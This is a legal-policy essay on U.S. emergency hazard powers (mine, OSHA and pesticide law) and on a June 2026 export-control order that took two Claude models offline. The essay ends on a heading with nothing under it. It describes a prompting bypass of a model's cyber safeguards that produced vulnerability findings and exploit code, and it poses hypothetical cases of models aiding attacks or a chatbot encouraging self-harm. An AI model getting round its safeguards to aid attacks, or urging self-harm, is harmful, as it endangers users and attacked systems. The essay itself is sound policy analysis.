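# Existing imminent-hazard powers and whether they could reach deployed AI models

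## What an emergency hazard power is and how it would meet an AI model

An imminent-hazard power is legal authority to stop a product or activity before the ordinary process ends, because serious harm seems near. The ordinary process is deliberately slow. An agency that wants a product off the market usually has to give notice, hold a hearing, write down its findings and defend them in court, and the seller can keep selling until the process ends. Because some harms can happen before then, legislatures have written exceptions into particular statutes for tainted food, dangerous mines and pesticides, and later for cars, aircraft and medical devices. Each exception has its own threshold and procedure, and applies only to the products or activities its statute covers.

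Nobody wrote the older emergency hazard powers with artificial intelligence in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from around 2024, surveyed existing laws that the U.S. government might use to track and license the most capable AI models. Its short answer to whether those laws could add up to a full regime was "no". An emergency stop requires much less, because the government needs only one applicable statute to take a model out of use for a few weeks. In June 2026, an export-control order took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline. Whether other statutes could apply depends on their wording and on the form in which a model reaches people.

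### Agency orders and court orders

Federal mine inspectors hold one of the strongest emergency hazard powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" in a mine determines the area affected and orders the operator to clear it, except for a few people the law exempts, such as those needed to fix the fault. The order must be in writing and describe the dangerous conditions in detail, and it stays in force until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The operator has 30 days to apply to an independent review commission, which must move quickly. Neither the commission nor any court may grant temporary relief, so the operator must comply while contesting the order.

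In most other American workplaces, the inspector comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and cannot order anyone out. Under *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, section 13 of OSHA's founding statute, the inspector can only warn the workers and the employer and tell them that a recommendation to seek a court order is going to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary may then petition a federal district judge, and only the judge can clear the site. An order issued without notice to the employer lasts five days at most. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker put at risk by that failure can sue to force the Secretary to go to court.

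The mine inspector's power is an agency order, which the agency issues itself and which binds at once, with any hearing or appeal afterwards. OSHA's power is court-ordered, so it must ask a judge to act. The difference in speed can be small, since a judge can sign a temporary restraining order (the shortest and fastest kind of injunction) within a day. The larger difference is that OSHA must persuade the judge first. For a collapsing trench, a photograph may be enough. But suppose an AI model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that its provider uses to prevent misuse) fail only after a particular sequence of prompts. Government lawyers would have to explain that quickly to a generalist judge, with the company's own engineers as opposing witnesses. Under an agency order, the company shuts down first and bears any losses from a mistaken order until review corrects it.

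### How near is "imminent"?

Pesticide law has the most developed emergency hazard power. With limited exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, which works as a licence. EPA can cancel a registration, but the manufacturer may insist on a full hearing, which EPA estimated in a 2024 order would take at least 18 months. In the meantime, EPA may suspend the registration if it finds an "imminent hazard". According to that order (Federal Register, 2024), this means that continued use during the time cancellation takes "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" (a second branch protects endangered species). "Environment" includes people, and "unreasonable" means that the risks outweigh the benefits.

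A harm is imminent if it will probably occur before the agency can finish its normal procedure. That reading goes back to a dispute over aldrin and dieldrin, two closely related insecticides. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, petitioned EPA in December 1970 to suspend both immediately. EPA began cancellation in March 1971 but refused to suspend them, and the group sued. EPA's reasons for refusing were that farmers mostly put the chemicals into the soil, where they do not travel far, and that use was falling.

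In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the record back because EPA had said it would weigh benefits against harms but discussed only the harms. Judge Leventhal's opinion also warned EPA not to confine "imminent hazard" to "a concept of crisis"; it was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during "the year or two" that the administrative process would realistically take. Congress rewrote the statute that October, and the present definition follows the same logic. EPA did later suspend aldrin and dieldrin, and the same court upheld the suspension, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975).

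A year or two is a generous idea of imminence, and Leventhal did not picture suspension as a thing done in a rush. The opinion likens it to a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds a defendant's conduct in check while the case goes on, and for which both sides normally get to argue. For real haste EPA has a further step, the emergency order, which it can issue with no prior notice at all. The statute leaves "emergency" undefined. In 1979 a federal court in Michigan, in *Dow Chemical v. Blum*, filled the gap by running the same reasoning one level down, as EPA explained in the Federal Register:

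| EPA's step | What the manufacturer gets first | When serious harm must be likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A full hearing, on request | No deadline; the product fails the test for registration |
| Suspension | Notice and an expedited hearing, on request | During the year or two that cancellation takes |
| Emergency suspension | Nothing | During the three or four months that a suspension hearing takes |

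Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* section, the emergency order expires after 90 days unless EPA has begun cancellation by then. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must start within five days of the request unless both sides agree to wait. The manufacturer can also go straight to a federal district court, but the court may only stay the order, and only if EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the required procedure. The order remains in force during these proceedings unless the court stays it.

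EPA has rarely taken this step. On 6 August 2024 it suspended every product containing DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used on broccoli, cabbage and onions, in what EPA (2024) called its first such action in almost 40 years. The previous one, against the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986, led to a case in which a federal appeals court disagreed with EPA. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) that EPA must meet a heightened burden for such orders.

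The main evidence on DCPA was a rat study in which fetuses showed disturbed thyroid hormones at a tenth of a dose that had no such effect on their mothers. EPA estimated that some people who handled the product were absorbing more than that fetal dose. In children, such a disturbance can lead to a lower IQ and poorer motor skills, and EPA thought nobody would be likely to trace these effects to a pesticide years later. An agency can therefore find an emergency from animal data and exposure estimates, without waiting for an identified victim. This matters for AI because the concern is often about what unknown users will probably do with a model in the near future.

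EPA's order took effect on signature, but it came eleven years after the agency first requested data. EPA demanded the thyroid study in 2013. It was due by January 2016, and AMVAC, the only manufacturer, delivered it in August 2022. EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023, warned the public in April 2024 and issued the order that August. The process took this long even though AMVAC needed EPA's licence and bore the burden of proving its product safe throughout. No federal agency registers general-purpose AI models, so none would start from that position.

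AMVAC had already promised to stop selling DCPA, but EPA went ahead because growers still held stock and the agency had no means of enforcing a voluntary promise. Cancellation followed quickly. FR Tracker lists a federal notice on 29 August about requests for voluntary cancellation and the final cancellation order on 23 October.

Mining law uses a similar term, "imminent danger", but requires the harm to be much closer. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears operators' appeals, threw out a withdrawal order in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991). An inspector had ordered people out because of a visibility problem. The commission held that the term means an impending threat that warrants immediate withdrawal, and that a serious hazard does not qualify just because it may hurt someone at some future time. This difference could decide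 a case about an AI model. A model that makes break-ins easier for anyone who cares to try looks like an imminent hazard on the pesticide reading, but on the mining reading the government would probably have to point to an attack that was about to happen.

### Acting first and hearing the owner afterwards

The Constitution forbids government to take property without due process of law, which ordinarily requires some kind of hearing beforehand, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In October 1906, Chicago health officials ordered a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction because they considered it putrid. The company refused, and the officials stopped all business at its warehouse. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing,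 because the owner could sue the officials afterward, and they would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit. The company had a reasonable argument that there was no emergency, since the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court left that judgement largely to the legislature and noted that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime.

Peckham also wrote that stopping the company's whole business to get at the poultry seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the Court did not rule on the point because the company's lawyer had not pressed it. His remark suggests that an order against one model, or one function of a model, would be easier to defend in court than an order closing a provider's entire service.

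The U.S. Supreme Court restated the exception in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), a challenge to a law that let federal inspectors halt surface mining on the spot. A district court had blocked the power, relying on three orders, all against one company, that had failed on appeal. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that protecting public health and safety justified acting first, that Congress had defined the danger closely enough to guide inspectors, and that the three failed orders were evidence that the review system worked. The Court left some room for later challenges, noting that a pattern of arbitrary orders might make a different case and quoting an earlier ruling that allows the hearing to come later "where only property rights are concerned".

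An AI company's servers, contracts and revenue are property, so under these cases a prompt hearing after the order would probably satisfy due process. Chatbot users may argue that the order also cuts off speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly, and cases about poultry and coal give the government little help against that argument.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so what an emergency order can achieve depends on where the weights are.

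With a hosted model, the weights stay on the computers of the provider or a cloud company, and users exchange text with the model over the internet. A single company has the technical ability to stop the service within minutes, but this cuts off everyone, including businesses that have built their own software on it. If cloud companies also sell access, the order has to cover them too. The provider can also take milder steps, such as going back to an earlier version, closing particular accounts, tightening the filters or switching off one capability. Leventhal urged EPA to consider similar partial measures for pesticides, such as suspending only some uses or capping the volume, before treating the choice as all or nothing.

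An app is often a thin layer over another company's hosted model, which gives the government three possible targets. An order to the app store stops new installations but leaves the app on phones that already have it. An order to the app's developer shuts down the service itself, if the developer is within the government's reach. An order to the model's provider can cut off the developer's access, but the developer may be able to switch the app to a rival's model fairly soon.

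An AI model in a physical device such as a toy can run on a remote server or on the device itself. If the toy sends a child's speech to a server and plays back the reply, shutting down the server silences every toy at once. If a small model runs on a chip inside the toy, someone has to send a software update or get the toys back from people's homes, which any product-safety regulator would recognize as a recall.

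Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it off. An order can stop the developer and hosting sites from offering further downloads, but it can do little else to limit the supply. EPA faced a milder version of this problem with the weedkiller DCPA, because growers had unknown amounts in their sheds. It responded in the Federal Register by banning all use of the product while allowing people to return it to the manufacturer. Stocks of a weedkiller eventually run out, but a model file can be copied indefinitely without loss, and returning it does not prevent the sender from keeping a copy. A holder with modest skill can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

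A model may be available through several of these routes at once, so an order that fully closes one can leave the others open.

### Five questions and three test cases

Whether a given power could stop a given model comes down to five questions.

1. **Is the thing within the agency's jurisdiction?** Jurisdiction is the set of things and people that a statute lets an agency regulate. EPA can suspend a pesticide because it is a pesticide, whatever else may be dangerous. The answer can change with the route. Export rules, as the Institute for Law & AI noted, generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restriction, so a model with secret weights may fall inside them while a freely downloadable one falls outside.

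2. **Is the harm of the right kind?** OSHA's power is for death and serious physical harm. Stolen data or a crippled payroll system would not count under wording like that, however large the loss. This question also takes in imminence, since the harm has to fall within whatever period the statute allows.

3. **Who decides, and how fast?** An inspector on site, the head of an agency and a federal judge are very different decision-makers. The DCPA chronology is a reason to count the months before the signature as well as the hours after it.

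4. **What can the agency or the judge order?** A power to stop sales does little about a service that is free. Some powers extend to use, recall or repair, and others stop at the seller's door.

5. **What review follows?** A mine operator gets a hearing but no temporary relief. A pesticide maker can ask a court for a stay within days. A company facing an order that it can freeze almost at once is in a much stronger bargaining position than one that must comply for months.

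Three imagined cases put different strains on these questions.

**Example A** is a hosted general-purpose model whose safeguards fail. Someone finds a way around its refusals and posts it online, and strangers begin using the model to attack computers. Stopping the model is technically easy because one provider controls the weights. Justifying an emergency order is harder because the first harm is damage to computers rather than physical injury, the attackers are not the provider, and millions of other people use the model for ordinary work, which counts heavily against an order where the law weighs benefits.

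**Example B** is a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, that encourages a user to self-harm. The harm is clearly physical, but it comes through conversation and falls on a few vulnerable people among a great many users. The chatbot may run in a phone app or a toy, and an agency with clear authority over the toy may have none over the app, even if the words are identical in both.

**Example C** is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded when a serious danger comes to light, such as the model giving the same help with attacks as the one in example A. Even if the developer cooperates fully by taking down the file, publishing a warning and releasing a safer version, every existing copy will keep working as before.

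## The export-control order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer, because the Commerce Department had told it to keep them from foreigners. No U.S. agency had done this to an AI model before. The department used export-control law, which lets the government decide which goods, software and know-how may leave the country. Congress did not design that law to stop a service within the United States.

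### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the heaviest safeguards Anthropic had yet used. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organizations could use it, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. The underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might make that ability available to anyone.

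Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. That evening, the company told customers that it had to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The letter formally imposed a licence requirement, telling Anthropic that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of the models (Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties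 for non-compliance. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter changing it, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order did not cover American customers. They lost the models because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how the company signs up its users. A provider that already checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including an American attacker working in the United States.

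Those cut off included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, presumably because the government could approve its users one organization at a time. Fable 5 stayed offline, and the second letter did not mention any change to its restrictions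 (Fortune, 2026).

The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

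Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to his letter as quoted by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Because those commitments extend to future models, Commerce gained some influence over products that the June order did not name.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Neither side disputes that someone got past Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much that mattered and about what happened before the letter.

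*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both accounts three days after the shutdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former "AI czar", gave the administration's. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. In remarks quoted by InfoQ (2026), he added that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

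Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not address the alleged refusal. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, that the vulnerabilities in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also said that all eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

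Kimi is the awkward case for the government because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a Chinese model could already do everything in the Amazon report, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence denied it none of the capabilities the report described.

The government's better argument is that the report was a warning of worse to come. Mayer Brown describes the concern that a bypass could open up the underlying model's full cyber ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of this. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the company also thinks universal jailbreaks will probably turn up eventually, so an official might reasonably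 ask how many narrow failures to wait for before stepping in. Anthropic answered that every model on the market has narrow failures, so treating one as enough reason to act would stop every new release.

The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", after a member asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler, when pressed about the analysis, pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, researchers from that office tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is better documented than the government's, but Anthropic has the most at stake. The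 office's findings would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a rule to control a new kind of item for everyone. It can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

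Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular Chinese customers. The letters often come before a public rule. The best-known one became public in August 2022, when Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed an immediate licence requirement on exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Public rules on advanced chips followed that October. Nvidia's letter applied to physical goods and named destinations, so the company could keep selling the same chips in most of the world.

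Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the export regulation at 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used in, or diverted to, a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

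Pesticide and mining law require the harm to be near, but neither of these grounds does. Commerce only has to judge a risk unacceptable, and it gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the models went on sale. No other power described so far comes close to that speed for a product of this size.

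The weak point is jurisdiction. Commerce can require a licence only for an export, or something its rules treat as an export, and only if the rules cover the item. Its case against Anthropic depended on several premises, any of which a court could have rejected.

### Is a model "technology"?

The act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a jet engine is a clear example. A model's weights fit the definition reasonably well, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights would affect only the few people who handle them, such as the company's foreign engineers.

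Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter did not say which other items the models were necessary for. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition of technology since at least 1996, so it cannot have meant AI models like these.

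The Trump administration had also given up an easier way to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An order does not require a listing, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it has its own entry on the list. But Commerce had to argue from general definitions when it might otherwise have cited a specific entry.

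### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

Sending a model's weights to a server in Canada would be an export in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the closest legal analysis of the order, examines whether those replies can count as the "release" of the model.

The idea of release comes from the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a blueprint to a foreign colleague in Texas can therefore require a licence. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access", because neither reveals the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees no weights, architecture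 or source code.

BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without handing over technology or source code, is not an export. The opinions are still on its website, and Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on them widely. Commerce could still change its position, but the opinions are good evidence of how the agency itself understood the words for more than a decade, and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for a new reading.

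Commerce's most promising reply is that distillation makes enough access to a model amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Someone can send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The same regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that reconstruction does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should turn a chat into one.

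The analogy is good, though a judge might find it too neat. Using automated accounts to distill a model may be far easier than reverse-engineering a large program, and BIS wrote the object-code exclusion before anyone could copy a system's skills by querying it. Even so, this argument would justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts much more easily than a rule that bars a Canadian from asking a single question.

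In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks the power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but courts are wary of reading much into bills that have not become law, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The text of the regulations and BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the order.

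### From a few countries to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person everywhere. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States.

Commerce could defend the worldwide licence requirement by pointing to the word "diversion" in the rule, which covers goods that may reach a forbidden user through someone else. A Chinese intelligence officer can presumably open an account that appears to belong to someone in Portugal. If a provider cannot tell such accounts from genuine ones, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it calls a worldwide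 licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Lutnick's second letter weakens the defence. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of approved partners, so Commerce evidently could distinguish between foreign nationals, given two weeks. A court would probably have asked why a Canadian programmer at a legal-software company posed the same risk on 12 June as an unknown account overseas.

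Section 4817, the other ground, covers "emerging and foundational" technologies and is not tied to particular countries. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick how the models had qualified as such a technology. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), says section 4817 requires an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce can identify one. If they read the statute correctly, the company cannot have had the benefit of that process, because it received Commerce's letter three days after launch. Kessler later testified that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review, but that does not explain how a technology qualifies for control under section 4817.

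### Published software

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic "a plausible out", since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. The exclusion seems a poor fit at first, because Anthropic kept the weights secret and sold access to the model rather than giving the software away.

Commerce's theory strengthens the argument for applying the exclusion for published material, though. If every reply releases the model to the person who asked, then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to nearly anyone willing to open an account, which begins to look like publication. If replies do not release the model, the customers abroad received no export. Commerce would have to argue that a reply discloses enough to count as a release but not enough to count as publication. It might point to the terms of use, which restrict what customers may do,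 because the exclusion is for material that people can pass on freely. The exclusion would not cover Mythos 5 either way, because that model was open only to selected partners.

### Outputs as the controlled item

Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, which avoids the question of release by treating the model's output as the controlled technology. Instructions for building an attack tool could be information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations already control, and a model that sends them to a user in another country has plainly released them.

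This is the most natural way to fit a chatbot into export law, and it would work well against a provider whose model was known to output one specific kind of forbidden information, but it does not fit the June order. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models and mentioned neither outputs nor the controlled items they might help to build. Outputs that do not exist yet are also only "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. The order cut off every reply, including those unrelated to cyberattacks. As Rozenshtein notes, Commerce would have to justify that as a precaution against inadequate guardrails, which raises again the factual dispute over the Amazon report.

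The case for the order looks weak on remote use and on its worldwide scope, and stronger on the weights. Commerce could have made a stronger case for a narrower order, such as one limited to the weights and to named countries. Such an order would have left Fable 5 running for almost everyone.

### Review in court and in Congress

Anthropic complied with the order, objected in public and negotiated, but did not sue. One of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It also said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

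Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The act exempts Commerce's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to contest a federal decision as unreasonable, so challengers mostly have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion also claimed that Fable's output was protected informational material, an argument that borrows from sanctions law.

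Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no court ruled on it. Withdrawal does not always end a lawsuit, because courts sometimes let a case continue when the defendant could easily resume what it was doing. Legion could have argued that this applied because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence. But a customer that has its model back has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

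The four House members asked questions that a judge might have asked. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether they gave the company a chance to fix it. The answers would settle the dispute over the alleged refusal. The members also requested the criteria and timeline for lifting the requirement or granting a licence. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day of the partial exemption.

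A pesticide maker facing an emergency suspension can demand a hearing that starts within days. Anthropic could either apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement or negotiate. It got its models back online in under three weeks, faster than most courts would have acted, in exchange for promises about future products.

### The same power in other cases

The June episode closely resembles example A, the hosted model whose safeguards fail, and it shows that export law can stop such a model overnight. Many safety statutes would not count damage to computers, but export law can still apply because it is concerned with who might get the technology. The shutdown concealed a gap in this power, which is that it concerns foreigners. A provider that learns to check nationality could comply with the next order by blocking only foreigners, which would leave American criminals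 with access.

Export law would not help in example B. A companion chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm gives no advantage to a foreign military, and only a very strained reading of the law would treat its conversations as controlled technology.

For Example C, the open-weight model already on thousands of computers, the obstacles are the exclusion for published software and the practical problem of existing copies. Both would be smaller if Commerce sent a letter before the developer posted the weights, and unreleased weights are the part of a model that best fits the definition of technology. But Commerce would then be stopping someone from publishing, which raises much stronger free-speech objections than cutting off a service does.

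### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other bodies 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). They were also to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release and help choose the trusted partners who would use them first.

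All of this was voluntary. The order ruled out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An essay in Just Security argued that the President could not have created one anyway, because the order cited no statute that would support it and courts would quickly have blocked it.

The June letter gave companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily with the government. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, a persistent critic of the administration, argues that the two episodes together amount to licensing without a licensing law, but concedes that restricting Anthropic's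 models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Two cases are weak evidence of a system, but Kessler's testimony supports the critics. A member of the House committee asked whether the government could force the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any company that stayed outside the voluntary process, and that the companies now knew this. An agency's power to issue a disputed order can influence companies even if the order would lose in court, because a company with a new product to sell may not want to wait for the ruling. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, laboratories were probably calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

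In early August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House then declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, this one on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

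In June, Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could act more openly. Once it had identified the technical features that worried it, BIS could publish a control in a category it keeps for newly sensitive items, so that every developer would know the threshold. Kessler told Congress in July to expect more rules on frontier releases, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

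As of December 2026, no court has decided whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. The wording Reuters quoted from Lutnick's 30 June reservation includes no end date, and Commerce could test the theory again just by sending another letter.

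## Powers to exclude risky suppliers: WeChat, TikTok, Kaspersky and Anthropic

Export law let the Commerce Department decide who could use an American model. Other statutes let the government exclude suppliers it distrusts, and since 2017 officials have used them against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok, and Anthropic. Officials mostly argue about who controls a product and what that party might do, and they seldom have to prove that the product has hurt anyone.

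### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and may then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Courts rarely second-guess the declaration, and the government doesn't have to hold a hearing first, so an order can take effect on the day the President signs it. A Chinese chatbot company would meet the foreign-interest requirement, but an American company serving American customers usually would not.

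The statute forbids the President to regulate certain things "directly or indirectly". One exemption protects personal communication that transfers nothing of value. Another, from 1988, protects the import and export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Courts later decided the TikTok cases on the word "indirectly".

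In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in another way. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a 6–3 decision on tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the act, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it gives the President no authority to impose them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). According to the law firm Paul Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. The decision does not affect the power to prohibit a transaction outright, which an order against an AI service would use.

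### Why the WeChat and TikTok orders failed

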